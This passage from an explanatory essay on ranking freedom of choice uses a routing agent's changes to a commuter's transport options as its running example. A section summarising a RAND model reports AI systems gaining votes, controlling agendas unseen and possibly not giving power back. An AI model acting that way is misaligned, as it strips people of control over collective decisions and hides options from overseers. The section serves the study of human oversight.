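These results rule out one way of repairing the counting axioms, and van Hees points to two approaches that avoid them. One is a weaker independence axiom, which Bossert and colleagues use to derive the ranking produced by Weitzman's recursion. It applies only when the new option is the closest to the others in each enlarged set. The 8:10 meets that condition when it joins the 8:00 and the 8:20, but when it joins the 8:20 and the 8:30, the 8:20 is the closest to the others. The axiom therefore doesn't apply, the contradiction doesn't follow, and the recursion ranks the two sets of three trains equally, as it should.

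The other way to avoid the problem is the attribute model, but it has the awkward consequence that the middle of three evenly spaced trains adds nothing to the other two. The 8:00 and the 8:10 together are worth 10 more than a single train. The 8:20 can add at most 10, its distance from the 8:10, so all three are worth at most 20 more than a single train. But the 8:00 and the 8:20 are already worth 20 more without the 8:10. Van Hees found the same result odd when the range measure produced it for moderate opinions. We can avoid it by giving each train some weight of its own, but then the distance from the 8:00 to the 8:20 no longer equals the sum of their distances from the 8:10.

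Ian Carter denies that freedom and variety belong in one ranking. In *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice* (2004), he separates freedom from freedom of choice and suggests that disputes about similarity may partly come from confusing them. Even if he is right, someone who wants to know what Bea has lost may still want to know how much variety she has lost.

### Who decides what is alike

Four journeys make six pairs. The class count needs a yes or no for each pair, maxi-max needs the pairs ranked, and the recursion needs six distances and a starting value. The attribute model can need as many as 15 weights, one for every group of journeys that might share something. Twenty options make 190 pairs but 1,048,575 possible attributes, so someone has to rule out most of the attributes in advance, as biologists do when they consider only recognized groups such as mammals.

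Weitzman took his distances between crane species from laboratory comparisons of DNA, and acknowledged that he used them mainly because somebody had already measured them. No laboratory can measure how different a bus is from a train. Even in biology, Bervoets and Gravel doubt that experts would agree that a chimpanzee differs from a bee exactly twice as much as a trout does from a salmon. Bossert and colleagues suggest relying on objective judgement or social norms rather than individual opinion. For example, we might judge whether two political parties are similar by comparing them on important issues such as tax and defence.

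Variety can also be measured from what people choose. Gaballo and Savaglio (2013), in *On Revealed Diversity*, treat a person's choice as more distinctive the fewer people share it. This method needs no outside judge of similarity, but because it measures the variety of choices, it can miss changes in the available options. For example, if every commuter already took the train, the score would stay the same when the agent cancelled all the buses.

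The word "important" in the comparison of parties suggests that judgements of similarity depend on values. Shnayderman (2016), in *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity*, argues against Carter that variety depends on whether options differ significantly, and that significance is a matter of value. He seems to be right, since similarity classes, like counts of options, depend on which differences matter to people. If only the blue bus had a wheelchair ramp, and Bea used a wheelchair, putting the buses in one similarity class would hide the loss of the only bus she could board.

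But deciding which differences matter is separate from deciding which options are good. Two people can agree that a train and a bicycle are very different while disagreeing about which is better. Knowing which option is better also doesn't settle which set of options is better. Bervoets and Gravel repeat a remark of Thomas Aquinas that an angel is worth more than a stone, but that two angels need not be worth more than an angel and a stone. A variety ranking still depends on value judgements about which differences matter, but fewer than we would need to put a value on each journey.

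Those judgements are not enough to exclude useless options. Suppose the agent ends Bea's train and opens a canoe route that takes four hours. If the canoe is at a distance of 8 from every other option, her score on the recursion rises from 24 to 27. Bervoets and Gravel propose a version that counts only options that some reasonable person would choose from the set, which would exclude the canoe. But suppose the agent adds a free taxi that Bea would prefer to every other journey under either of her tastes. The taxi is then the only option anyone would choose, and her score falls to that of a person with no choice. Bervoets and Gravel concede that this limits the rule's usefulness as a measure of freedom.

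## Rankings that use what people value

Sen once compared being allowed only to hop home from his office on one leg with being allowed only to walk. Barberà and colleagues report that he thought it absurd to say the two give him the same "effective freedom". The counting rule gives that result, and so does any variety ranking on which all single options tie. To rank the two cases differently, we need to know what people prefer. But a ranking can use preferences in several ways, and some of them give most of Bea's options no value.

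### Judging a set by its best option

Economists usually value a set of options by its indirect utility, which is the value of its best option alone. If Bea is certain to have taste A, her four journeys are worth 10 to her, because the train is worth 10. If the agent removes the other three journeys, her set is still worth 10, but removing only the train lowers its value to 6.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, showed that a single axiom leads to this approach. If one set is at least as good as another, adding the second set's options to the first makes no difference:

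if A ≽ B, then A ~ A ∪ B

A complete and transitive ranking satisfies this axiom exactly when it compares sets by their best options, under some ordering of the options. The axiom is plausible if Bea knows her taste in advance. But if she doesn't know which of two equally likely tastes she will have, the train alone is worth 5 on average and the bicycle alone 4, while having both is worth 9, because each morning she can take whichever suits her.

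### Uncertain tastes

Kreps's main theorem deals with this uncertainty. A person faces a set of options today and picks one tomorrow, after learning which taste they have. The set is worth the expected value of its best option:

V(A) = Σ p(s) × max over x in A of u(x, s)

Here s is a possible taste, p(s) is its probability, and u(x, s) is what option x is worth under that taste. For Bea, the expected value is the average of the values of her best journey under taste A and her best journey under taste B.

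| Change | Best under taste A | Best under taste B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| End the blue bus | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| End the bicycle route | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| End the train | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Leave only the train | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The blue bus no longer matters, but the train and the bicycle both do, and leaving only the train is the worst change. This fits most people's first reaction to the example better than counting does. (Some AI measures take a similar average, with randomly generated goals in place of tastes.)

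The result depends heavily on the probabilities. If taste A has probability p, leaving only the train gives Bea 10p, while cancelling the train gives her 6p + 8(1 − p). 10p is larger when p is above two-thirds. An agent that was 70% sure of Bea's taste would therefore rather take away three of her journeys than cancel the train.

Kreps's theorem identifies the rankings that someone could produce in this way. A complete and transitive ranking has such a representation exactly when it satisfies monotonicity and a second axiom, indifference independence:

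if A ~ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ~ A ∪ B ∪ C

If adding some options to a set makes no difference, adding them to a larger set that contains the first makes no difference either. For example, if the blue bus adds nothing to the red bus, it also adds nothing to the red bus and the train.

These axioms exclude very little. Barberà and colleagues point out that if a ranking has no ties, the second axiom holds automatically, so any such ranking that satisfies monotonicity has a representation of Kreps's kind. Even the counting rule has such a representation. Suppose Bea has four equally likely tastes, and under each a different journey is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing. Her expected value is then the number of journeys she has left, divided by four. Foster describes a related result for a measure by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which assigns probabilities to utility functions. If every ordering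 of the options is equally likely, Arrow's measure can reduce to counting.

The attribute model of variety has the same form. We can treat each attribute as a taste that any journey with that attribute satisfies, and its weight, after scaling, as the probability of that taste. Counting, adding up attributes and taking Kreps's expected value are then the same calculation with different lists of tastes. Someone who counts options calculates as if Bea wanted exactly one of them and were equally likely to want each.

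Many lists of tastes can produce the same ranking of sets, so we can't tell from the ranking which list is right. For example, we could lower the probability of taste A to one quarter and double its values, then raise the probability of taste B to three quarters and cut its values by a third. Every expected value in the table would stay the same. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) obtains the uniqueness that Kreps's result lacked by using a richer collection of sets, which include lotteries between options. A routing agent would still need some evidence about what Bea might want.

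Options can also be valuable as backups. Barberà and colleagues describe a model by Barberà and Birgit Grodal in which people know their tastes but not which options will be available. Suppose Bea is certain to have taste A, the train runs on 80% of mornings, and each bus independently runs on 90%. Her four journeys are worth 8 + 0.2 × 0.99 × 6, or about 9.19. Without the blue bus, the remaining journeys are worth 9.08, and the train alone is worth 8. Both losses now leave her worse off, even though her taste is certain. Kreps's framework can represent this too, if we treat a cancelled train as worth nothing that morning.

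People who distrust the probabilities can use Foster's "effective freedom" ranking, which doesn't need them. It puts one set of options, A, at least as high as another, B, only if A's best option is at least as good as B's under every possible taste. The table's two taste columns are enough to apply it. Ending the blue bus changes nothing, and every other change is a loss. Leaving only the train is worse than ending the bicycle route. But the ranking doesn't compare ending the train with either of those changes, because ending the train is better under one taste and worse under the other.

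### What a reasonable person might want

Kreps uses tastes that Bea herself might turn out to have. In 1982 the economists Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed using the preferences that a reasonable person could have in her position, even if she doesn't have them. This matters when someone has interfered with a person's preferences. If the village chieftain has talked Jill out of engineering, closing that profession is no loss to her by her own tastes, but it is still a loss if a reasonable person in her position could want it. Likewise, if an agent persuaded Bea to hate cycling, ending the bicycle route would seem harmless by her own tastes, but not by reasonable ones.

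Nehring and Puppe (1999), in *On the multi-preference approach to evaluating opportunities*, studied what the two approaches have in common. They compared only sets where one contains the other, and made two assumptions. Adding an option never makes a set worse (monotonicity), and an option that adds value to a set also adds value to any smaller set inside it (contraction consistency). Using Kreps's work, they showed that any such ranking matches some list of preferences. A set ranks above a smaller set inside it exactly when, under at least one preference on the list, the larger set contains an option better than everything in the smaller one. We can read the list as tastes a person might have, or as reasonable points of view that the person may be certain not to adopt.

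Nehring and Puppe think that a compromise between two reasonable preferences should also be reasonable, but that a compromise between two likely tastes need not be likely. Taste A ranks the train first, the buses second and the bicycle last, while taste B reverses this order. Someone who liked the buses best would fall between the two. If that preference is reasonable, ending both buses is a loss, even though the train and the bicycle remain and Bea will never want a bus on those mornings.

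Jones and Sugden tried to turn the idea into axioms and reached a contradiction. They called an option "significant" in a set if some reasonable person would strictly prefer it to everything else there. They then required three things:

- All single options give equal freedom.
- Adding a significant option increases freedom.
- Adding an insignificant option leaves freedom unchanged.

Suppose every reasonable person prefers the train to a four-hour canoe trip. Someone who can only take the canoe gains freedom when the train becomes available, so {train, canoe} ≻ {canoe}, while someone who can already take the train gains none from the canoe, so {train, canoe} ~ {train}. But the first requirement implies {train} ~ {canoe}, and no transitive ranking can satisfy all three relations.

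Sen would drop the first requirement. Sugden instead questioned the second, drawing on the idea, which goes back to John Stuart Mill, that choice is valuable because making choices develops a person's faculties. Choosing among three closely matched options may take a lot of thought, but adding a fourth that is obviously better removes the need to think. This is a good objection if the aim is to measure practice in choosing, but it is a poor reason to withhold an excellent train service from Bea.

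### Counting the options that matter

Another way to use reasonable preferences, which Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 1998, is to count only the options in a set that are best under at least one of those preferences. Romero-Medina counts only those that a reasonable person could still choose if every possible option were available. Foster turns effective freedom into a complete ranking by counting every possible option, available or not, for which the set has something at least as good under each reasonable preference. If tastes A and B are the only reasonable preferences and the four journeys are the only possible options, the three counts are as follows.

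| Change | Best among those left | Best among all four | At least matched by those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| End the blue bus | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| End the bicycle route | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| End the train | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Leave only the train | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On Pattanaik and Xu's count, Bea gains freedom when the agent ends the train service, because her score rises from 2 to 3. While all four journeys exist, nobody would choose a bus, so neither bus counts. Without the train, the two buses tie for best under taste A, so both count. If everyone slightly preferred the red bus, the score would stay at 2, and losing the train would make no difference to her measured freedom. Pattanaik and Xu's second rule corrects this by leaving out an option if, under every reasonable preference, the other set in the comparison has something better. When we compare Bea's journeys before and after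 the loss of the train, this rule leaves out the buses, and the original set wins by 2 to 1.

Romero-Medina's count has a different flaw. Nobody would pick a bus from all four journeys, so the count never includes the buses, even when they are Bea's only substitute for a cancelled train. By this count, leaving her only the train is no worse than ending the bicycle route alone. Foster's count avoids both mistakes in this example. It still includes the blue bus after the agent has ended it, because Bea has something at least as good under either taste.

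Puppe and Xu's rule compares two sets, A and B, by counting how many options in each are essential in A ∪ B. An option is essential in a set if removing it would reduce the freedom the set offers, perhaps because the option is best under some reasonable preference. Puppe and Xu show that if every set has exactly one essential option, the rule becomes indirect utility.

This ranking can be intransitive because which options count as essential depends on the two sets being compared. The set without the train and the set with only the train together contain all four journeys, of which the train and the bicycle are essential. Each set has one essential option, so they tie. The set without the train also ties with the set without the bicycle, for the same reason. If the ranking were transitive, having only the train would then be as good as having the train and both buses. But when we compare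 those two sets directly, the bicycle is absent and a bus is best under taste B, so the larger set ranks higher.

The rule can even rank sets of options in a cycle. In an example adapted from Puppe and Xu, a tram is better than any of three buses under every reasonable preference, but a bicycle and a ferry are each still best under at least one. The three buses beat the bicycle and ferry by 3 to 2, and the bicycle and ferry beat the tram by 2 to 1. Yet the tram beats the three buses by 1 to 0, because the buses are no longer essential once the tram is available. An agent that followed this rule could replace the buses with the tram, then the tram with the bicycle and ferry, and then bring back the buses, and each step would count as an improvement in Bea's freedom.

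### Putting value or number first

Another approach is to measure value and number separately and then combine them. In 1994 Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu studied two rules that give one of them priority. The value-first rule compares the best options and uses the number of options only to break ties. The number-first rule does the reverse. If Bea has taste A, they rank her five situations like this, with 1 as the best position:

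| Change | Best journey | Journeys left | Value first | Number first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| End the blue bus | 10 | 3 | 2= | 2= |
| End the bicycle route | 10 | 3 | 2= | 2= |
| End the train | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Leave only the train | 10 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The two rules disagree about whether one excellent option is better than several worse ones. Barberà and colleagues explain the two axioms that separate them. The value-first rule ranks the best option in a set above all the others together, while the number-first rule ranks any two options above a single one, even if both are worse than it. Bea with taste A would have to choose between having only the train and having a bus and a bicycle that she will never ride. It is hard to see why she should choose the second.

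Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu also considered a more cautious rule that requires an advantage in both value and number. It doesn't rank ending the train against leaving only the train. Another of their rules compares the best options, then the second best, then the third, and so on. Under taste A, this rule makes ending the blue bus worse than ending the bicycle route, because Bea's third-best journey would be a bicycle worth nothing instead of a bus worth 6. Someone who cares about variety would consider ending the bicycle route worse.

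Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen instead let value and number trade off. They count the possible options that are no better than the best one in the set, multiply that count by a weight λ₁, and add the size of the set multiplied by a weight λ₂. For Bea under taste A, having only the train scores 4λ₁ + λ₂, while having everything except the train scores 3λ₁ + 3λ₂, so having only the train is better if λ₁ is more than twice λ₂. The axioms don't determine these weights, so somebody still has to decide how many poor journeys make up for losing a good one.

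All of these mixed rules give some credit for worthless options. Potoms and Lauwers (2012), in *Ranking opportunity sets, indirect utility and indifferences*, discuss an example of Sen's in which a person with twelve equally good options gains a thirteenth, being beheaded at dawn. They propose comparing the best options first and then counting only the options that tie for best. Under this rule, the option of being beheaded adds nothing, and losing one of the twelve still counts as a loss. But the rule has the same problem with near-duplicates, because once the train has gone, it counts a third identical bus as a gain for Bea with taste A. Potoms and Lauwers show that their rule differs from indirect utility on only one axiom, which concerns whether having two equally good options is better than having one of them.

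### Gravel's impossibility results

Sen had suggested keeping set inclusion as the criterion of freedom and using preferences to settle the comparisons it leaves open. Gravel (1994), in *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice*, examined whether this could produce a consistent ranking. Besides transitivity, it involves two conditions:

- Freedom: a set that contains all of another set's options and at least one more ranks above it.
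- Preference: if neither set contains the other, the one with the better best option ranks higher, and sets with equally good best options tie.

Three sets are enough to show the clash. Suppose Bea has taste A, and let

P = {red bus, train, bicycle}, Q = {red bus, train}, R = {blue bus, train}

P contains every option in Q plus the bicycle, so P ≻ Q. R neither contains nor is contained in P or Q, and the train is the best option in all three sets, so P ~ R and R ~ Q. Transitivity then implies P ~ Q, which contradicts P ≻ Q.

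Gravel proved that this combination is transitive only if the person's preferences already include the criterion of freedom. In effect, the best option in a larger set must always be better than the best option in any smaller set inside it, so freedom adds nothing to the ranking. Gravel (1998) ranked pairs consisting of a chosen option and the set it came from, like Sen's x/S, and showed that a transitive ranking of these pairs cannot give freedom any importance of its own either. For example, Bea takes the train in all three cases, but train/P must be better than train/Q while both tie with train/R, which violates transitivity.

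People who care only about what Bea gets will give up the freedom condition and treat all three sets as equal. Those who value choice for itself can reject the tie between P and R by arguing that three journeys offer more freedom than two, even though neither set contains the other. The value-first rule does this and is transitive. Barberà and colleagues think the impossibility is less serious than it looks because it depends on the restrictive assumption that only a set containing another can offer more freedom. They seem right, but anyone who rejects the assumption needs another measure of freedom, and counting options and measuring their variety both have problems.

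A third possibility is to give up full transitivity. Gravel found that the strict comparisons remain consistent without any further assumption, and only the ties can be inconsistent. But ties matter if an agent may make any change it judges harmless. It could replace P with R, and then R with Q, and the ranking would count neither step as a loss. Bea would end up without her bicycle route, even though the same ranking would count a direct change from P to Q as a loss.

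### When an extra option is unwelcome

Almost all of these rankings accept monotonicity, so they never count Bea as worse off for having an extra option. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin challenged this in his 1982 essay *Is More Choice Better Than Less?* He argued that choosing takes time and effort and, more interestingly, that once people can choose something, others can blame them for not choosing it. Once a prenatal test is available, for example, others can blame parents for a child's disability that nobody would have blamed them for before, and the parents can't avoid this by declining the test.

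Bea could have the same trouble with her bicycle. Her employer will excuse her when the train breaks down if it is her only way to work, but may expect her to cycle ten miles in the rain if there is also a bicycle route. She might reasonably prefer that the route did not exist, even though nobody forces her to use it. Unlike the difficulty of choosing from a very large menu, this problem can arise from a single extra option.

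We could describe the options more fully, so that "taking the train when one could have cycled" is different from "taking the train because there is no other way". *Extended preferences and freedom of choice* uses preferences over both the chosen option and the set it was chosen from, and allows freedom of choice to raise or lower a person's welfare. Dekel and colleagues allow a person to prefer commitment in some circumstances, as a dieter might prefer a restaurant with no dessert menu. On either approach, a list of what each journey is worth is not enough, because an agent also needs to know how the presence of one option affects the others.

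A cruder response is to make every inferior option count against a set. *Ranking opportunity sets, averaging versus preference for freedom* (Potoms and Lauwers, 2013) discusses one group of rules which requires that if x is better than y, {x} ranks above {x, y}, which ranks above {y}. An inferior option might make a set worse because of temptation, limited attention or the effort of thinking. When two sets have equally good best options, these rules favour the one with fewer inferior options. If Bea has taste A, they would rank leaving her only the train above leaving her all four journeys.

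Dworkin's argument doesn't show that people are generally better off without inferior options. The bicycle route harms Bea because of what her employer will expect, but the blue bus may not harm her. An agent that removed options on that general principle could take away nearly everything and count it as a benefit. To justify ending the bicycle route for Bea's sake, the agent would need a reason specific to that route, and preferably her agreement.

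## Options that depend on what other people do

A routing agent affects a whole city, not just Bea. Measuring its effect on everyone by scoring each person's options separately and adding up the scores gives the wrong result when one person's use of an option takes it away from someone else.

### Cohen's locked room

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the best-known example in 1983. Ten people are in a locked room with one key. Any of them could use it to leave, but once one person has left, nobody else can get out. Suppose nobody tries. Cohen argued that each person is free to leave, since nobody is in the way, but that they are collectively unfree, since they cannot all leave. He thought workers under capitalism were in a similar position. Any one of them might be able to start a business, but only because most of the others don't.

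If we count options person by person, each of the ten prisoners has two, staying and leaving, which makes 20 in total. The total would also be 20 if the door were open. But an open door would let any group of prisoners leave, so there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes, while Cohen's door allows only 11, because either nobody leaves or exactly one prisoner does.

Now suppose one prisoner has a robot that fetches the key and lets her out. Leaving was already one of her options, but the other nine prisoners have each lost that option. Before the robot moved, the total of 20 did not reflect that using one of the ten ways out would remove the other nine.

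Counting joint outcomes would reveal the difference between the two doors. But a warden who controlled ten separate doors could also produce 1,024 outcomes, and the prisoners would control none of them. A measure therefore has to account for who can bring about which outcomes.

### What a person can secure

Economists describe options that depend on other people's choices with a game form, which lists the people involved, the strategies open to each of them, and the outcome of every combination of strategies. Adding everyone's preferences turns it into a game. Bervoets (2006), in *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context*, argues that giving other people new strategies can increase or reduce a person's freedom. Someone who walks in a forest every weekend may stop going when a new law lets the neighbours hunt there, although the law doesn't forbid the walk. But if a country that allowed only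 traditional medicine let its doctors practise modern medicine too, patients would benefit without gaining any new strategies.

Suppose Bea has taste B and chooses between cycling and taking the bus. A delivery company's robots have to use the road, but an agent proposes to let them use the cycle path at any time. The table shows what each outcome is worth to Bea.

| | Robots on the road | Robots on the cycle path |
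|---|---|---|
| Bea cycles | 8 | 1 |
| Bea takes the bus | 4 | 5 |

Bervoets proposes two rules for ranking game forms by one person's freedom. The Max rule uses the best outcome in the whole table, which is 8 for Bea both before and after the change. The MaxMin rule finds the worst outcome that each of her strategies could lead to and takes the best of these. While the robots have to use the road, she can guarantee herself 8 by cycling. Once they can use the path, cycling guarantees her only 1 and the bus guarantees 4, so her score falls from 8 to 4 even though she still has the same two strategies.

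The two rules share two axioms. If nobody has any choice and only one outcome is possible, game forms are ranked in the same order as the person ranks their outcomes. Adding a strategy for the person makes no difference if that strategy by itself would be worse for them than the ones they already have. The rules disagree mainly about other people's strategies. Max requires that giving someone else more strategies never lower the person's freedom, while MaxMin requires that it never raise it. Each rule also needs a weaker axiom that rules out some changes in the opposite direction. Under Max, for example, a new strategy for the robots can't raise Bea's freedom if she would be worse off with that as their only strategy.

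A ranking can satisfy both conflicting requirements only if other people's strategies never affect a person's freedom. Bervoets points out that this assumption is implicit in ordinary rankings of option sets.

Neither rule handles Cohen's room well. Suppose each prisoner cares only about getting out. Under Max, the room scores the same as one with its door wide open, because each prisoner's best outcome is to leave. Under MaxMin, it scores the same as a room with no door, because another prisoner might take the key first. Bervoets calls Max too naive to be a proper measure of freedom and finds MaxMin more acceptable. MaxMin seems the better guide for an agent that might harm bystanders, but it is extremely pessimistic. If the robots used the cycle path on only one morning in a thousand, Bea's score would still fall to 4.

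Both rules evaluate a game form by a single outcome, and Bervoets suggests that adding up the values of all the outcomes might work better. With only one person, both rules reduce to indirect utility, so neither counts the loss of the blue bus as a loss to Bea. They also leave out actions that change which strategies someone else will have later. Bervoets's examples are a surgeon who restores a patient's ability to walk and a driver who injures another motorist. Cancelling a train is such an action, because the routing agent moves first and Bea then chooses from what is left. Describing it properly requires a game form in which players move in turn.

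Few others have tried to rank game forms by freedom. Bervoets (2009), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Predictability of Outcomes in an Interactive Setting*, found no such ranking apart from Bervoets's own, and listed the 1998 work of Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy among studies of option sets. The paper instead ranks game forms by predictability. It counts the different outcomes that could follow each of a person's strategies, depending on what the others do. In one example, three people choose at the same time, and the first person has two strategies, one with four possible outcomes and the other with three. The CardMin rule scores this person by the smaller count, 3, and the CardMax rule by the larger, 4. Under both rules, a lower score means more predictable outcomes.

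Predictability is part of what the robots take from Bea, but freedom involves more than that, because a prisoner alone in a cell with nothing to decide has a perfect predictability score of 1. Bervoets agrees that freedom of choice shouldn't be reduced to predictability.

*A new approach to procedural freedom in game forms* assigns each person two sets of outcomes, those they can actively bring about and those they can actively prevent. These sets distinguish Cohen's door from an open one. With an open door, a prisoner can ensure that she leaves and prevent herself from being shut in, but with Cohen's door she can do neither.

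### Does it matter what the others want?

Bervoets leaves out other people's preferences on the grounds that a person's freedom shouldn't depend on what the neighbours want. But the tenth prisoner can walk out whenever she likes if the other nine are happy to stay, and she probably can't if they are all desperate to leave. The game form is the same in both cases, yet it would be odd to say that she is equally able to leave.

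*Measuring Freedom in Games* (Rommeswinkel, 2020), by contrast, ranks game forms together with information about how people behave in them. The ranking also depends on who controls the result. For example, a coin toss that gives someone an apple or a banana may be worse than letting the person choose, even if they are equally likely to choose either fruit.

The economist Kaushik Basu raised a closely related problem in 1987, in a review of Sen's work on capabilities. Schokkaert, in *The capabilities approach*, explains it with an economy of two people who trade two goods. To put numbers on it, suppose Bea has 8 apples and 2 loaves, her neighbour Carl has 2 apples and 8 loaves, and one apple trades for one loaf. Bea can apparently get any combination of ten items, including 2 apples and 8 loaves. But if Carl insists on 5 of each, only 5 of each remain for Bea. Most of these combinations are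 available to her only if Carl chooses differently.

In a market with many buyers, one person's choices hardly affect prices, so it is reasonable to treat Bea's budget as fixed. That assumption is weaker if one agent buys for a million users at once.

Basu's point also applies outside markets. What anyone manages to do or be depends partly on other people's actions, so a capability set has no definite contents until we say something about those actions. Schokkaert asks how to compare a person's capabilities in two games where the person has the same strategies but other people have different ones, and leaves the question open. A less ambitious alternative is to record what people actually achieve and whether they had a choice about it, which avoids having to describe everything each person could have done.

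### How evenly options are spread

Even if we could measure each person's options separately, the total wouldn't tell us who had them. Economists who study equality of opportunity have tried to rank distributions of option sets by how even they are. The simplest rule comes from the economist Laurence Kranich's *Equitable opportunities* (1996). It counts each person's options and prefers the distribution with the smaller difference:

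(A, B) is at least as equitable as (C, D) exactly when | #A − #B | ≤ | #C − #D |

Here A and B are the first and second person's sets of options under one arrangement, and C and D are their sets under another. #A is the number of options in A, and likewise for the other sets.

Suppose Carl can get to work only by blue bus or train, while Bea has all four journeys. The routing agent's changes then have these effects:

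| Change | Bea's options | Carl's options | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| End the blue bus | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| End the bicycle route | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| End the train | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Leave only the train | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

By Kranich's rule, leaving only the train is the most equitable result, although Bea and Carl both lose options and neither gains any. The rule is meant to measure only equality, so an agent that followed it alone could improve its score by destroying services. The same problem arises without counting options. *Equitable Opportunities in Economic Environments* (Kranich 1995) requires that a distribution in which everyone has the same options be at least as equitable as any other, and Bea and Carl would have the same options if only the train were left.

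With more than two people, we can average the differences in the number of options between all the pairs. If four people have 1, 3, 9 and 9 options, the average difference is 5. If the second person gains two options, their lead over the first person grows from 2 to 4, but they get closer to the other two, so the average difference falls to about 4.7. Kranich concludes that we can't judge whether a change makes two people's options more equal overall without looking at everyone else's.

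Kranich's rule also does not depend on which options people have. In *The Measurement of Opportunity Inequality*, Ok and Kranich (1995) compare distributions like these two. In the first, one person has {red bus, train} and the other has {train, bicycle}. In the second, both people have all three journeys. Within each distribution, both people have the same number of options, so Kranich's rule ranks the two distributions equally. Ok and Kranich's ordering ranks the second as more equal. Their ordering also does not rate an agent's leaving only the train as an improvement, because it compares two distributions only if they contain the same options overall.

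Ok and Kranich's ordering adapts the standard idea that moving income from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality. In their version, the person with fewer options gains one that the other person has, and the other person keeps it. If Bea can take the red bus or cycle and Carl can only take the train, letting Carl cycle too makes them more equal without taking anything from Bea. This makes sense for a public path or the right to vote, but not for Cohen's key, which only one prisoner can use. The theory therefore leaves out the conflicts between people that made adding up their options misleading.

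*On opportunity inequality measurement* adds that we essentially cannot extend the income principle to options unless we rank each person's set of options by its size. A theory of equality built on transfers of options would treat a second bus as being as valuable to Carl as a train.

### Who can decide together

People also make many decisions together, and an AI system can weaken their control over those decisions without changing anyone's individual options. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND report by Moon and Boudreaux (2026), models this using social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group that can settle a decision if its members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions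 are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

Consider a transport committee of five people that decides by majority vote. Any three members are a minimal decisive coalition, and there are ten such groups. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI could reduce human agency, and each could happen to this committee:

- **Human disenfranchisement:** fewer people take part in decisions. If the city automates the work of two members and abolishes their seats, three people remain and any two of them can decide.
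- **AI enfranchisement:** AI systems gain decision-making power. If four AI members join the original five people, a majority is five votes out of nine. There are now 126 minimal decisive coalitions, and only one of them is entirely human. It contains all five people, so a single dissenter is enough to make the rest depend on AI votes.
- **AI agenda control:** an AI system influences which alternatives reach the people who decide. If it reduces ten transport plans to two before the meeting, the committee still has all its votes but can't choose any of the other eight plans.

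Agenda control may be the hardest to notice. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), a RAND interview, Boudreaux says that people wouldn't know about the options an AI had excluded. A count of decisive coalitions based only on the final vote wouldn't show the change either. We would have to check which groups of committee members could get each of the original ten plans adopted, and we would find that for eight of them, no group could.

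Measuring each person's options separately can miss all of this. After the four AI members join, each person on the committee can still vote for or against any proposal, and Bea still has four ways to get to work. But a simple majority of the five people can no longer decide a vote on its own. Bea's options may not change until the committee closes a service that most of its human members wanted to keep.

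In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This doesn't by itself imply that humans have lost control, because a committee of five people that requires unanimity also has exactly one minimal decisive coalition, consisting of all five. So we need to know who is in the coalitions as well as how many there are. A larger number of coalitions doesn't imply more human control either, since the number rose from 10 to 126 when the AI members joined.

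Moon and Boudreaux want to identify the point beyond which a loss of human control could become irreversible. Boudreaux gives practical reasons for expecting irreversibility: AI systems in control might not give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing the systems from many institutions could be very expensive. A model of coalitions can't establish how strong these effects are, because that is an empirical question. In June 2026, RAND was still developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making.

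It is also unclear how to identify decisive coalitions outside formal votes. A committee might keep all its human members and its full agenda but approve whatever an AI system recommends. Its formal coalitions would be unchanged, but the people in them would no longer be deciding much. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. But overrides could also be rare because the recommendations are good, so auditors would need a way to tell whether the committee would reject a bad one.

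## Surveys that measure capabilities

The measures described so far start from a list of what a person can do. Researchers who study poverty and health rarely have such a list, so they use interviews and statistics to try to find out what people can do. Much of this work builds on a model by Sen, which also explains why a list of transport services is not yet a list of Bea's options.

### From resources to capabilities

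Sen begins with a person's resources, such as money, food or a bicycle. People use the characteristics of these resources to achieve functionings, the things a person is or does, such as being well fed or travelling to work. Anand, Hunter and colleagues (2009), in *The Development of Capability Indicators*, write Sen's capability set as

Q = { f(c(x)) }

Here x is a bundle of resources available to the person, c(x) gives the characteristics of those resources, f is a way of using them, and f(c(x)) is the resulting combination of functionings. Q contains f(c(x)) for every x and f the person could choose.

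A conversion factor is anything that affects how well someone can turn resources into functionings. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) applies Sen's model to AI and separates personal factors from social ones. Its example is an older woman who wants to read library books. She needs good enough sight, knowledge of the language and the strength to travel. She also needs a library she can reach and social norms that do not bar her from it.

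An agent can shrink someone's capability set without changing their resources. If a routing agent sends heavy lorries down Bea's road, she still owns her bicycle, but she may no longer be able to cycle to work safely.

What people do does not reveal what else they could have done. A record of meals would be the same for Sen's fasting person and his starving one, though only the fasting person could have eaten. A researcher usually observes one combination of functionings and has to learn about the rest of the capability set Q in some other way.

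### Asking people what they could do

The most direct way to measure people's options is to ask them. Anand and colleagues wrote a questionnaire with more than 60 indicators, based on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities. The list covers a life of normal length, good health, safety from violence, the use of one's mind, emotional ties, planning one's own life, living with others as an equal, concern for nature, play, and control over one's political and material surroundings. In the UK, 1,048 people completed the questionnaire online in February 2005.

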